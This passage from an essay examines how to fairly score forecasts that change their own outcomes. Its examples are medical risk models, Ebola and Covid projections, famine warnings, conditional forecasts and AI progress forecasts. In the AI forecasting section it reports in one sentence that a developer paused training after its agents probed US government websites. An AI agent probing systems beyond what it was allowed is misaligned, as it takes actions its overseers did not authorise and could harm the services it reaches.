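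Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones, and that when everyone had radiotherapy, 70 of those with slow tumours and 50 of those with fast ones survived six months. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours, so 70 of those patients still survive under the new policy. Without radiotherapy, only 30 of the patients with fast tumours survive. The gap between the groups has grown from 20 patients to 40, so the model ranks patients more accurately than before.

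| | The clinic gives a drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack | The hospital stops radiotherapy for patients with poor prospects |
|---|---|---|
| **AUC before the model guided treatment** | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| **AUC afterwards** | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| **Effect on 200 patients** | 20 fewer heart attacks | 20 more deaths within six months |

A hospital that withdrew models when their AUC fell and kept them when it rose would make the wrong choice in both cases. The Brier score would not help with the radiotherapy model either. It stays at 0.23 because the model gives fast-tumour patients a 50% chance, and a 50% forecast gets the same score whatever happens to the patient.

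A calibration check would reveal a change, since the model predicted 50% survival and only 30% of patients survived. But the heart attack model also fails that check, even though using it saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result. If a model was calibrated on the old data and is still calibrated after doctors start using it, then either the doctors treat every group as they did before or the treatment makes no difference to the groups whose care has changed. Either way the model has not helped anybody, so steady calibration, which might reassure a regulator, is a sign that the model is useless for choosing treatment.

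Their proofs cover a simple case with two types of patients, where doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody. In that case, three facts are enough to tell whether a model that changed outcomes did good or harm: whether the predicted event is desirable, what the old policy was, and whether the AUC rose or fell. In simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also note that American and European drug regulators recommend monitoring medical AI mostly for predictive performance, which would miss these cases.

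Retraining can then make the harm permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives the patient a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted chance of at least 10%, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. The death goes into the next training set, and the next model gives similar patients an even lower chance.

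### How medicine recovers the untreated risk

Researchers can avoid the feedback by testing a model on records from before doctors used it. This shows whether the predictions were right under the old treatment policy, but the records become less relevant as medicine changes. They also already include the effects of the treatment patients received, as the pneumonia case shows.

Another approach is to look at the patients who went untreated and adjust for how they differ from those who were treated. Suppose the clinic's model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of a heart attack if untreated. Fifty of them are frail, with a true untreated risk of 60%, and 50 are robust, with a risk of 20%. The doctors notice frailty and give the drug to 40 of the frail patients but only 10 of the robust ones. Among the 50 left untreated, 6 of the 10 frail patients and 8 of the 40 robust ones have a heart attack.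 That is 28%, so without the adjustment the model again seems to have overestimated the risk.

The clinic can correct this if it recorded who was frail. The 10 untreated frail patients represent all 50, so each counts five times, and each of the 40 untreated robust patients counts 1.25 times. The weighted total is 30 heart attacks among the frail and 10 among the robust, or 40 in 100, which is what the model predicted. The method fails if doctors acted on something they didn't write down. It also fails if they treated every frail patient, because then there are no untreated frail patients to represent the rest.

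Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a trial that randomly gives some doctors access to the model and not others, then compares how their patients fare. This measures whether using the model helps patients rather than whether its predictions are accurate. A hospital that wants to help its patients often doesn't need to know how accurate the predictions are.

### The 2014 Ebola projection

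In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. It projected about 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. These baseline forecasts assumed that nobody would step up the response and that people would not change their behaviour, for example by burying the dead more safely.

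The CDC's model was a spreadsheet that sorted patients by how well they were isolated. A patient with no effective isolation infected an average of 0.3 people a day for six days, or 1.8 in all. The daily figure was 0.02 for patients in treatment units and 0.03 for those isolated at home or in the community. In the model, about 18% of Liberian patients were isolated in late August, so the average patient infected about 1.5 people and the epidemic grew. If 70% were isolated, the average would fall to about 0.65 and the epidemic would shrink roughly as fast as it had grown. Meltzer and colleagues used the model to show that each month of delay would roughly triple the daily number of cases at the peak. They also wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" once governments delivered the help they had promised.

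The three affected countries had reported 22,092 cases by 25 January 2015, according to *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2015). That total includes Guinea, which the projection had left out. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compares projected and reported cases by country for 27 December 2014.

| Country | Projected cases if nothing changed | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
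| Liberia | about 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | about 7,600 | 9,409 |

The CDC's modellers regard the projection as a warning that worked. In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues write that it was among the reasons American officials recommended a rapid increase in aid, and that ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion by March 2015. They cite Washington and Meltzer's *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (2015), which estimates that Liberia would have had 9,097 more cases by 31 October if nobody had been in a treatment unit or community care after 23 September.

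The timing makes it hard to give the projection much credit for what happened in Liberia. By the CDC's own count, weekly cases there peaked in mid-September, before the projection came out on 26 September. WGBH's *What Should Liberia Do With Its Empty Ebola Treatment Units* (2015) reports that the American treatment units opened after cases had begun to fall sharply. The 11 units treated 28 Ebola patients, and nine treated none, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Stars and Stripes' *11 US Ebola treatment centers treated only 28 patients*. KFF's *With Many U.S.-Built Ebola Treatment Units Empty, Health Officials Draw Lessons* records that many officials told the Times that residents' own cheap and quick measures had done far more than the units. A Washington Post article carried by Central Maine called the predictions behind the American effort "far too bleak".

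Liberians who stopped washing the bodies of relatives were mostly reacting to the deaths around them, not to the CDC's Ebola projection. Their behaviour violated the projection's assumptions, but it was not a policy response to the projection.

The CDC's later modelling also suggests that the Liberian baseline was too high even for an epidemic with no prevention. The September paper put Liberia at about 6,000 reported cases by the end of that month, doubling every 15 to 20 days, which implies about 18,000 to 25,000 by the end of October. Washington and Meltzer later estimated about 15,300 with no isolation from 23 September, although that scenario should be worse than the September baseline, which assumed some isolation. The shortfall therefore probably came partly from forecast error, partly from Liberians' own precautions and partly from outside aid, but nobody has convincingly separated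 the three.

The projection for Sierra Leone was only about a fifth too low, but that accuracy may have been a coincidence. *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone* (Kucharski, Camacho and colleagues, 2015) estimated that the extra treatment beds there averted 56,600 cases. That figure includes unreported cases and runs into February, so it is not directly comparable with the 7,600. But if it is even roughly right, an epidemic without extra help would have been several times larger than the CDC projected, which means the baseline forecast was badly wrong and the response happened to bring the real number back towards it.

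Epidemiologists can at least estimate how many Ebola cases a response prevented, because they know roughly how the disease spreads and can run a model without the treatment beds. But the models they use for this share many assumptions with the forecast they are assessing.

### Scoring scenarios that did not happen

During the Covid-19 pandemic, American modellers tried to deal with the problem by publishing several projections at once. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, set up in December 2020, asked independent teams what would happen under four sets of assumptions. In most rounds, these sets combined two uncertain factors with two values each, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant. Four to nine teams took part in each round and projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths 12 to 52 weeks ahead. The Hub combined their projections into an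 "ensemble", a kind of average that preserves disagreement between models.

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) judged the scenarios and the models separately in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, because at most one or two of the four scenarios could resemble what happened. A projection can miss because its assumptions did not come true or because the model was bad, and the modellers are at fault only in the second case.

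Howerton and colleagues first compared the scenarios' assumptions with later data. Fourteen rounds had 28 uncertain factors, but the data allowed a check on only 19. For 14 of those, the true value fell between the low and high assumptions for most or all of the period. New variants were the biggest problem. In half the rounds, a variant that no scenario had included took over, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The researchers discarded every week after that point, a fifth of the total. For the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenario closest to reality, or two where they could not choose between them. They scored the models on what was left, 31% of all the combinations of scenario and week.

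On these, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the true figure only about 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for the typical individual model. The researchers measured accuracy with a score that penalises ranges for being too wide and for missing the outcome. On that score, the ensemble beat a simple forecast that numbers would stay where they were by 46% for cases, 39% for hospital admissions and 58% for deaths. It did worse than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, which used newer data, and it anticipated only 24% of increases.

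If the models were good and the researchers had correctly identified the scenarios closest to reality, projections for those scenarios should have scored best. They did in only 24 of 42 comparisons, so in the other 18 the ensemble may have been right for the wrong reasons. Howerton and colleagues also acknowledge that the scenarios are selected after the outcome is known, which could make the Hub's projections look better than they were.

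Howerton and colleagues did not grade the scenarios that did not occur. This limits the method's use for policy, because the value of a scenario often lies in the comparison with one that did not happen. The Hub's projections with and without wide use of an updated booster vaccine directly informed the decision to recommend it to most age groups in September 2022. After that decision, no data could show how many people would have gone to hospital under a narrower recommendation. Howerton and colleagues say that judging the Hub as a guide to interventions would need a separate analysis, which they did not attempt. Masks, distancing and other restrictions were the government actions most like a mobilisation, but they could not compare the early scenarios' assumptions about these with reality, because they found no good record of how well people complied.

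### Forecasting only a few weeks ahead

The CDC's January 2015 Ebola update projected cases only twelve weeks ahead and gave a range for each country, based on slightly better or worse isolation of patients. The ranges for reported cases by 20 March were 13,500 to 20,100 in Sierra Leone and 4,600 to 7,200 in Guinea. The World Health Organization's counts in late March were about 11,800 and 3,400, both below the projected ranges because, even over twelve weeks, the response improved more than the forecast had assumed.

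Many epidemic forecasters therefore forecast no more than four weeks ahead. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2021), Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues collected forecasts from thirteen teams over ten weeks in autumn 2020, while both governments were tightening restrictions. The teams forecast cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, but the evaluation focused on the one- and two-week forecasts, because changes in restrictions affect those less.

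Short-term epidemic forecasts can be scored fairly because government decisions take time to affect the data. Someone who catches Covid-19 today may take five days to develop symptoms and several more to get tested and enter the statistics. If a government closes restaurants on Monday, most of the cases it reports that week come from infections that had already happened, which the forecast can't change. Deaths lag further behind infections, so forecasts of deaths can be scored fairly over a longer period.

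Short-horizon forecasts that come too late to affect an outcome cannot help prevent it, but they are still useful for preparation. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes near-term forecasts as a guide to operational planning. A hospital that postpones surgery to free beds does not change how many people are already infected. Similarly, the company that moved its staff out of Ukraine before the invasion prepared for it without affecting whether it happened.

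### Famine projections that include food aid

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government set up in 1985 after famines in Ethiopia and Sudan, has the most practical routine for handling the action it expects in response to its warnings. Its analysts rate each area on the five-step Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, which runs from Minimal through Stressed, Crisis and Emergency to Famine. An area is in famine when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished and hunger kills at least two people in every 10,000 each day. FEWS NET publishes a map of present conditions and projections for roughly the next eight months.

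The projections are all-in forecasts because they count food aid that donors have planned and funded and are likely to deliver. The maps also carry an exclamation mark wherever the analysts think conditions would be at least one step worse without aid. For example, they would expect a district in Crisis with an exclamation mark to be in Emergency or worse without it. Other symbols mark places where at least a quarter of households get a quarter or more of their calories from aid. The maps therefore show both the forecast and, roughly, how much it depends on the response.

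David Backer and Trey Billing's *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa, 2009–2020* (2021) compares the step that analysts projected for each area with the step they assigned once the projected period arrived. There are thousands of such pairs, far more than any warning service has for wars. One weakness of the comparison is that FEWS NET supplies both the forecast and the later classification, so an error in how its analysts read conditions could appear in both. Another is that hunger usually changes slowly. If nine areas in ten stay on the same step from one period to the next, someone who always predicts no change will be right 90% of the time, so the areas that changed step are the informative cases.

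The exclamation mark is much harder to verify. If aid arrives and the district stays in Crisis, the all-in forecast was right, but nobody has observed the Emergency that the aid is supposed to have prevented. If the aid doesn't arrive, the forecast may be wrong through no fault of the analysts, but the judgement behind the exclamation mark can be tested. A scorer therefore needs to know how much food the analysts assumed would arrive and how much people received.

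Famine warnings are still easier to score than warnings of an attack that never comes, because famine has degrees and a country that narrowly escapes it leaves evidence of how close it came. In September 2022, analysts projected famine in the Somali districts of Baidoa and Burhakaba for the last three months of the year, because the aid expected at the time would not be enough. Donors sent more, and the analysts never classified either district as in famine. Several kinds of evidence helped show whether the warning had been a false alarm. Surveys had measured malnutrition and death rates before and during the relief effort, aid agencies knew whom they had fed, and a study for the World Health Organization and UNICEF later estimated 43,000 excess deaths in Somalia that year.

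### Which of these methods suit national security?

Some security work already resembles medicine. A cyber defence agency may send thousands of warnings a year about flaws in common software. Some organisations fix the flaw within days, others ignore it, and the agency can later find out which organisations attackers broke into. Careful organisations both act on warnings and have better defences, so the agency would have to allow for that, much as the clinic allowed for frailty. Warnings about smuggling routes, or about terrorist suspects when police can watch only some of them, allow similar comparisons.

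Researchers lack a comparison group for invasions and nuclear crises, because these events are rare and no government will ignore a credible warning for the sake of a study. Doctors also refuse to withhold a drug they know works, but when they disagree about whether to treat, they can compare patients who were treated with similar patients who were not. A country can respond to each crisis in only one way. Allied governments sometimes respond differently to the same warning, but the adversary faces all of them at once, so the ally that did nothing does not show what would have happened if no one had acted.

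Forecasting over short horizons also works for strategic problems that change slowly. A government that learns today of a rival's missile programme can do little to change how many missiles the rival will have next month, so a forecast of that number can be scored. But a mobilisation can change an adversary's mind within days, and a forecast with a horizon short enough to avoid that effect would leave the army no time to move.

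Governments could keep better records with little effort. A cabinet office could note what it did after each warning and when, and analysts could copy FEWS NET by stating which planned measures they had assumed and whether they expected a worse outcome without them. Secrecy makes this harder, since the decisive measure may have been a private phone call that no analyst heard about. Better records would still spare scorers the Hub's difficulty with masks and distancing, where nobody knew what people had done.

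The medical and epidemic methods rely on a stable relationship between action and effect, which even a good record would not supply here. A change in hospital rules does not alter how a tumour responds to radiation, and Ebola spreads by the same routes whatever modellers publish. But an adversary studies how its neighbour reacts and can adapt. If Egypt learned from the spring of 1973 that Israel found mobilisation expensive and embarrassing, even a perfect measurement of what the May alert achieved would have been a poor guide to what another would achieve in October.

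## Does forecasting each policy option separately solve the problem?

A conditional forecast gives a separate probability for each action the consumer might take. In the border crisis, the service would tell the cabinet that the chance of an attack in the next two weeks is 80% if the army stays in barracks and 32% if it mobilises. After the cabinet decides, the scorer grades only the forecast for the action the cabinet took. Boeken and colleagues point out that climate scientists already work this way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projects future temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution.

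Forecasting each option separately removes the unfairness to the forecaster whose accurate 80% forecast had an expected Brier score of 0.45 once the cabinet heeded it. If the cabinet mobilises, the scorer uses her 32% forecast, and her expected score is 0.22. If the cabinet ignores her, the scorer uses her 80% forecast, and her expected score is still 0.16.

Separate figures also show the cabinet what it would gain by acting. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an online essay, argues that when climate scientists allow for society's response in a forecast, it may sound mild enough to weaken that response. With conditional forecasts, they can publish both the disaster that would follow inaction and the outcome they expect if governments act. The essay also suggests that some disagreement about the risks of advanced AI arises because one forecaster assumes strict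 regulation and another assumes none. They might find that they agree if each forecast both cases.

### Why a correct forecast exists again

In the Covid-19 example, no single figure could be correct, because policymakers ordered social distancing only after a high forecast and distancing always worked. The forecaster could instead give two figures, a 100% chance of many infections without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Policymakers then choose distancing because it has the lower figure, and infections stay low, as forecast. The other figure is also correct, because there would have been many infections without distancing. The same approach works for the border crisis, where the cabinet mobilised only if the forecast exceeded 50% and no single figure was correct. The forecast "80% in barracks, 32% mobilised" is correct whatever the cabinet's threshold, because neither figure depends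 on which action the cabinet chooses.

Boeken and colleagues show that this relies on the forecast affecting the outcome only through the recorded action. In that case, the chance of an attack after a mobilisation is the same whatever the forecaster said, and that chance is the correct forecast. They also prove a converse for an analyst who knows which things can influence which others, but not how strongly or in what direction. If the forecast can affect the outcome by any other route, the analyst cannot rule out that, whatever the forecast, something along that route will make it false.

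### When the adversary reads the forecast

A leak creates such a route. Suppose a newspaper prints the service's paper, and the neighbour's generals read the forecast chance of an attack if the army stays in barracks. If the figure is above 50%, they conclude that the cabinet has discovered their plan and call off the attack. If it is 50% or lower, they think surprise is still possible, and the chance of an attack is 80%. The cabinet leaves the army where it is. A forecast of 80% would be wrong because the generals would call off the attack, and a forecast of 10% would be wrong because the chance would then be 80%. No figure for the army in barracks is correct, so the adversary's reaction recreates the problem that conditional forecasts solved for the cabinet.

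The scorer could try to fix this by treating the leak as part of the action and asking for four forecasts, one for each combination of mobilising or not and leaking or not. That works if the generals react only to the discovery of their plan. It fails if they react to the forecast figure itself, as they do here, because the forecast for no mobilisation with a leak still changes its own outcome. Disclosure is sometimes a deliberate attempt to change the adversary's plans, as when Zamir proposed publicising the Egyptian plan in October 1973 and when the United States disclosed intelligence before the invasion of Ukraine. A service that wants to be scored on conditional forecasts has to keep the figures secret from the adversary, or at least publish the evidence without them.

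Vague descriptions of the action also break the condition. If the cabinet moves two brigades after a mild warning and six after a severe one, and both count as "mobilised", the chance of an attack after a mobilisation depends on how severe the warning was. More exact descriptions solve this but require many more forecasts. Ten yes-or-no measures produce 1,024 combinations, most of which will never occur.

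### The option nobody tried

Boeken and colleagues distinguish between a forecast that is correct for the actions the consumer might actually take and one that is also correct for the others. Only the first kind of correctness can be checked. Suppose the cabinet mobilises in every crisis and attacks follow 32% of the time. One service forecast an 80% chance of attack if troops stayed in barracks and 32% if they mobilised. Another forecast 33% and 32%, which implies that mobilising barely reduces the risk. Both services have the same Brier score, 0.22, for as long as the cabinet keeps mobilising.

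The parliamentary committee wanted to know whether the country had been in danger. That question is about the 80% figure, a baseline forecast that nobody can check once the cabinet mobilises. Conditional forecasts stop the scorer from penalising a warning because the government heeded it, but they leave the warning itself unscored. The Covid-19 modelling hub had to accept the same limit when it evaluated only the scenarios closest to what happened.

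If the cabinet sometimes leaves the army in barracks, the scorer can test each figure on the crises where it applies. But the two groups of crises may differ in how dangerous they were, and conditional forecasts don't remove that difference.

### When the cabinet knows more than the forecaster

Cabinets act on information about the danger, some of which never reaches the forecaster. The chance of an attack *given that* the cabinet mobilised can therefore differ greatly from the chance of an attack *if* it were to mobilise.

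Suppose half of all border crises are grave and half are mild. In a grave crisis, the chance of an attack is 80% if troops stay in barracks and 32% if they mobilise. In a mild one, the chances are 10% and 4%. The forecaster cannot tell the two kinds apart, but the cabinet can, because an allied leader always telephones when a crisis is grave. The cabinet mobilises troops in grave crises and keeps them in barracks in mild ones.

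| | Mobilised | In barracks |
|---|---|---|
| **How often attacks follow, on the record** | 32% | 10% |
| **How often they would follow if the cabinet did the same in every crisis** | 18% | 45% |

Mobilising cuts the risk of attack by 60% in both kinds of crisis, but in the record attacks are more than three times as common after a mobilisation. A forecaster who reports the figures in the top row has an expected Brier score of 0.15, where lower is better. One who reports those in the bottom row, which describe what mobilising achieves, has 0.22. The score therefore favours the forecaster whose figures would mislead a new minister into keeping the army at home. If the minister did so in every crisis, attacks would rise from 21% of crises to 45%.

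This kind of hidden information can also make the forecast affect its own target again. Suppose an alarming forecast persuades the cabinet to mobilise in mild crises as well as grave ones. The share of mobilisations followed by an attack then falls from 32% to 18% because the cabinet now mobilises in milder crises too, although mobilising works no better than before. Boeken and colleagues therefore require that the forecast affect the outcome only through the recorded action, and that no hidden factor influence both the action and the outcome.

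If the forecaster also knew about the telephone calls, she could give one pair of figures for grave crises and another for mild ones, which would solve the problem. Some cabinets might share what they know, but ministers also act on private conversations, impressions of a foreign leader and rumours they would rather not write down. A scorer who doesn't know about these can't correct for them, just as the clinic could not have adjusted for frailty if its doctors had not recorded it.

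### Why lying about an option can pay

The forecaster may also have a reason to misreport. Computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed this in 2010, and Boeken and colleagues adapt their example. Put in terms of the border crisis, the government wants its neighbour to withdraw some troops and can either ask a third country to mediate, which has a 50% chance of success, or impose sanctions, which have a 25% chance. The government will choose whichever option the forecaster rates higher.

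If she reports both figures honestly, the government chooses mediation and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she says instead that mediation has only a 20% chance, the government imposes sanctions. Her 25% forecast for sanctions is correct, which gives her a better expected score of 0.19. The lie halves the government's chance of success. The government never tries mediation, so nobody catches the lie, and over many such cases her record will show perfect calibration.

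Her forecast for the option the government takes is correct in either case, so she gains only because sanctions, which usually fail, are more predictable than mediation. She is again steering the government, this time in its choice between options.

In the border crisis, this incentive makes war more likely. An honest forecast of "80% in barracks, 32% mobilised" leads the government to mobilise and has an expected score of 0.22. A false forecast of "80% in barracks, 85% mobilised", which suggests that mobilising would provoke the neighbour, keeps the army at home and has a better expected score of 0.16. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* describes an extreme case, in which the best option has several equally likely outcomes and a bad option is certain to produce the worst one. An expert graded on the Brier score would recommend the bad option because he can predict its outcome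 perfectly.

The same weakness affects markets that forecast each option. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a separate betting market on the outcome of each policy. The decision-maker would adopt the policy with the best price, and the organisers would cancel all bets on the others. Oesterheld and Conitzer write that Othman and Sandholm seem to have been the first to notice that this gives traders bad incentives. A trader who pushes down the price of an option that is then not chosen gets the money back, even if the low price was wrong.

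Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, sets out the general form of Othman and Sandholm's result. If the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, and the scorer applies the same formula whichever option is chosen, no scoring rule can both reward accuracy about that option and leave the expert with no reason to lie about the others. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on how to reward written advice, explains the general cause, which is that the advice determines what anyone can observe when the decision-maker always follows it and sees only the result of the chosen action.

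### A theorem about ordinary scoring rules

In the mediation example, the forecaster lied only about the option the government rejected. Boeken and colleagues prove that she may also gain by being wrong about the option the government takes. Their theorem covers ordinary scoring rules, which use only the forecast for the chosen action and the outcome that followed. They assume that the forecast affects the outcome only through that action, so that a correct forecast exists, but they assume nothing about how the decision-maker turns forecasts into decisions. Then, for every ordinary rule that gives different scores to different forecasts in the usual way, an incorrect forecast has the best expected score with some decision-maker.

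The proof uses an example with two options, one hard to predict and one easy. The decision-maker chooses the easy option only after hearing a slightly wrong forecast for it. The forecaster therefore has a reason to give that forecast, accepting a small error to be scored on the easier question.

A government could plausibly make decisions this way. Suppose the government in the mediation example is angry with its neighbour and will impose sanctions if they have at least a 30% chance of working. Otherwise it will accept mediation. If the forecaster honestly gives sanctions a 25% chance, the government accepts mediation and her expected score is 0.25. If she says 30%, the government imposes sanctions and her expected score is (0.30 − 0.25)² + 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.19. She gets a better score even though her forecast for the option the government chose is five percentage points too high.

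The theorem also holds for decision-makers who always leave every option some chance of being chosen, as long as the score is of the ordinary kind. It doesn't cover scores that weight each result by how likely the decision-maker was to choose that option. Even with an ordinary score, a forecaster may have no reason to lie to a particular government. If mobilising stopped nine attacks in ten, the honest forecaster's expected score after a mobilisation would be 0.07, and a forecast that kept the army at home would only make it worse. But a scorer who doesn't know how the cabinet reacts can't pick a Brier-like rule and be sure that it encourages honesty.

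### Grading the error without the difficulty

Since the trouble comes from the predictability of the chosen option, Boeken and colleagues suggest removing that part from the score. The scorer collects the cases in which the consumer took the same action after the same forecast, and compares the stated probability with the observed frequency. Because small samples differ from the true chance by luck, the scorer subtracts a correction:

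estimated error = (observed frequency − forecast)² − observed frequency × (1 − observed frequency) / (number of cases − 1).

Suppose a service forecasts a 32% chance of attack before each of twenty mobilisations, and eight attacks follow, a rate of 40%. The squared gap is 0.0064 and the correction is 0.0126, so the estimated error is slightly below zero, and chance easily explains the gap. If the service had forecast 80% each time, the estimated error would be about 0.15, far too large to be explained by chance.

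Under this score, a forecaster gains nothing by steering the government from mediation to sanctions, because an honest forecast has an expected error of zero for either option. Saying 30% to get sanctions would worsen her score slightly. But she would not be penalised for falsely saying that mediation has a 20% chance, since the scorer still has no data on mediation. The method also needs repeated cases in which the same action has the same chance of success. Two are enough for the formula, but the estimate would then be mostly noise. Over several decades, a government might collect twenty cases of sanctions that it is willing to treat as similar, but it is unlikely to collect twenty mobilisations on the same border.

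### Paying the forecaster by the result

Another approach is to reward the forecaster when things turn out well for the decision-maker, rather than when her forecast is accurate. If the government wants its neighbour to withdraw, it pays her if the neighbour withdraws, whatever she forecast.

The argument for honesty here is that her expected payment depends only on which option the government takes. The government takes the one that her forecasts show to be best. If her forecasts are honest, that is the option she believes is best, so a false report could not raise her expected payment. In the mediation example, a payment of $1 for success is worth 50 cents to her on average if she is honest and 25 cents if she steers the government to sanctions.

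It does not make her accurate, though, because she would get the same payment for saying 99% and 1%, or any other figures that put mediation ahead. Oesterheld and Conitzer recover some of the lost information by selling her the stake instead of giving it away. Suppose each share pays $1 if the neighbour withdraws, and the first share costs one cent, the second two cents, and so on. If she expects the government to use mediation, she buys until the price reaches 50 cents, which shows that she puts the chance of success at about 50%. Fifty shares cost $12.75 and pay $25 on average, a profit of $12.25. If she steered the government to sanctions, she would stop at 25 shares and expect a profit of only $3.

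They also prove that a decision-maker can get little more than this. Rules that never give an expert a reason to recommend a worse option can reward honesty about which option is best and the average result it will bring, but not about, for example, how uncertain that result is. A cabinet could not use such rules to get honest separate estimates of the chance of a small raid and the chance of a full invasion, unless the average happened to reveal both.

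Boeken and colleagues get round this by assuming that the decision-maker knows the best option is better than any other by at least some margin. It can then add a bonus for accuracy that is too small to outweigh that margin. Suppose the bonus for the mediation forecast is 20 cents multiplied by one minus the Brier score. Honesty is then worth 50 + 15 = 65 cents on average, and steering to sanctions is worth 25 + 16 = 41 cents. The liar still gets a slightly larger bonus, but not enough to make up for losing the better option. However, a government seldom knows the margin between its options before it has heard the forecasts, and when the options are close, the bonus has to be tiny.

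The short argument also depends on the government doing whatever the forecasts show to be best. Suppose a war would cost the country 100 and mobilising costs 10. The chance of attack is 60% if the army stays in barracks and 24% if it mobilises, so staying put costs 60 on average and mobilising costs 34. But a nervous cabinet refuses to mobilise unless the forecast chance of attack with the army in barracks is at least 70%. A forecaster whose pay depends on the country's losses will therefore say 70%. The exaggeration serves the country, and the payment scheme is working as intended, but the committee that later reads her forecasts will find that they were false.

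An expert who cares which decision the government makes usually has an incentive to misreport her forecasts (Boutilier 2012, *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*). An air force that forecasts the results of air strikes and of a blockade would be an example. Boutilier proposes compensating the expert for what she loses from the decision, but the decision-maker then has to know, at least roughly, how much she loses.

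Oesterheld and Conitzer find that a scheme for rewarding several experts must not let any of them profit if the decision-maker's project fails. For example, a firm must not let its advisers bet against its shares, because an adviser who had done so would want the firm to choose badly. A government using such a scheme cannot reward a dissenting analyst by letting her bet that the official policy will fail, even though she may be the one most worth hearing. It also cannot pay analysts according to how much they changed its mind.

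Payment by result suits a consultant better than an intelligence service. ODNI's directive requires analysts to be politically independent, and an analyst who gains when a policy succeeds is not. Payment by result also leaves the committee's question unanswered. A service paid for peace would be paid after every quiet fortnight, including those when no attack was coming. On average the payments encourage good advice, but a payment is weak evidence that a particular warning was right. A service with peaceful neighbours would also look better than an equally skilled one with aggressive neighbours.

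*Beyond Self-Resolution* describes a way to grade a recommendation that comes closer to answering the question. Whether or not the government followed the advice, the scorer works out how valuable the recommended action would have been, given a fact the action could not have changed. In the border crisis, that fact might be whether the neighbour's leader had signed an order to attack before the brigades moved. If he had, the advice to mobilise was good. A committee reporting within a year would rarely have the order, and even with it would need to estimate what mobilising achieves against an adversary who has signed one.

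### A forecast that assumes full speed

Forecasts of AI progress show these difficulties in practice. The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, regularly forecasts when AI systems will reach certain levels of ability. One of these is the "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its August 2026 update, the group estimated that progress had been about 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace. Some of its three forecasters' own estimates are later, and one forecaster gives a 60% chance that it will arrive by January 2030.

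All these dates assume that progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible", without, for example, a government slowing it down. The group admits that its earlier forecasts were unclear about this. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. A scorer cannot settle what those forecasts predicted, because the forecasters did not agree on whether to allow for slowdowns.

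At least one leading developer has since slowed down. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again, after its agents probed US government websites, and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The stated reasons were security incidents, and nothing suggests that the AI Futures forecasts caused the pauses. The pauses affect scoring regardless, because the forecasts describe an option that OpenAI has not fully taken.

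A two-week pause hardly matters for a forecast that looks years ahead, but a long one would. If the Automated Coder arrives before January 2030 in spite of the pauses, it would presumably have arrived by then at full speed too, so the scorer can count the 60% forecast as having come true, for a Brier score of 0.16. If it has not arrived by then, the scorer cannot tell whether the forecast was too optimistic about the technology or the pauses caused the delay. If the scorer left out these unclear cases, the event would have happened in every case that remained, and forecasters would score best by always saying 100%.

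People could also disagree about whether the condition failed at all. One of the three forecasters thinks that difficulty getting AI systems to behave as intended may delay the Automated Coder. If a company stops training because it cannot yet keep its agents under control, one scorer might call that a choice to go slower than was technically feasible, and another might call it a technical obstacle that the forecast should have anticipated. The group could avoid some of these disputes by saying in advance which kinds of pause count as a choice to go slower.

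The group could also forecast more than one policy option. The updated model simulates the leading company's training run, which the group says allows it to predict the effects of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. It could publish one date for full speed, another for a six-month halt and another for a cap on computing power, each with a definition that outsiders could check. If a six-month halt then took place, a scorer could grade the forecast for it, but the full-speed forecast, which is the one most likely to persuade a government to order the halt, would remain untested.

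## Can hidden forecasts, random responses or rival forecasters give a fair score?

The most direct way to test a baseline forecast is to make sure that, some of the time, nobody acts on it.

### Forecasts that stay sealed

An intelligence service could write down the chance of an attack in the next fortnight and seal the forecast in an envelope. An official would then draw lots to decide what happens to it. Nine times in ten, the cabinet would open the envelope at once and nobody would score the forecast. One time in ten, the envelope would stay shut until the fortnight was over, and a scorer would then compare the forecast with what happened. The scored forecasts could not have changed their own outcomes, because nobody would have read them beforehand. As long as the forecaster could not tell in advance which envelopes would stay shut, she would get her best average score by writing what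 she believed.

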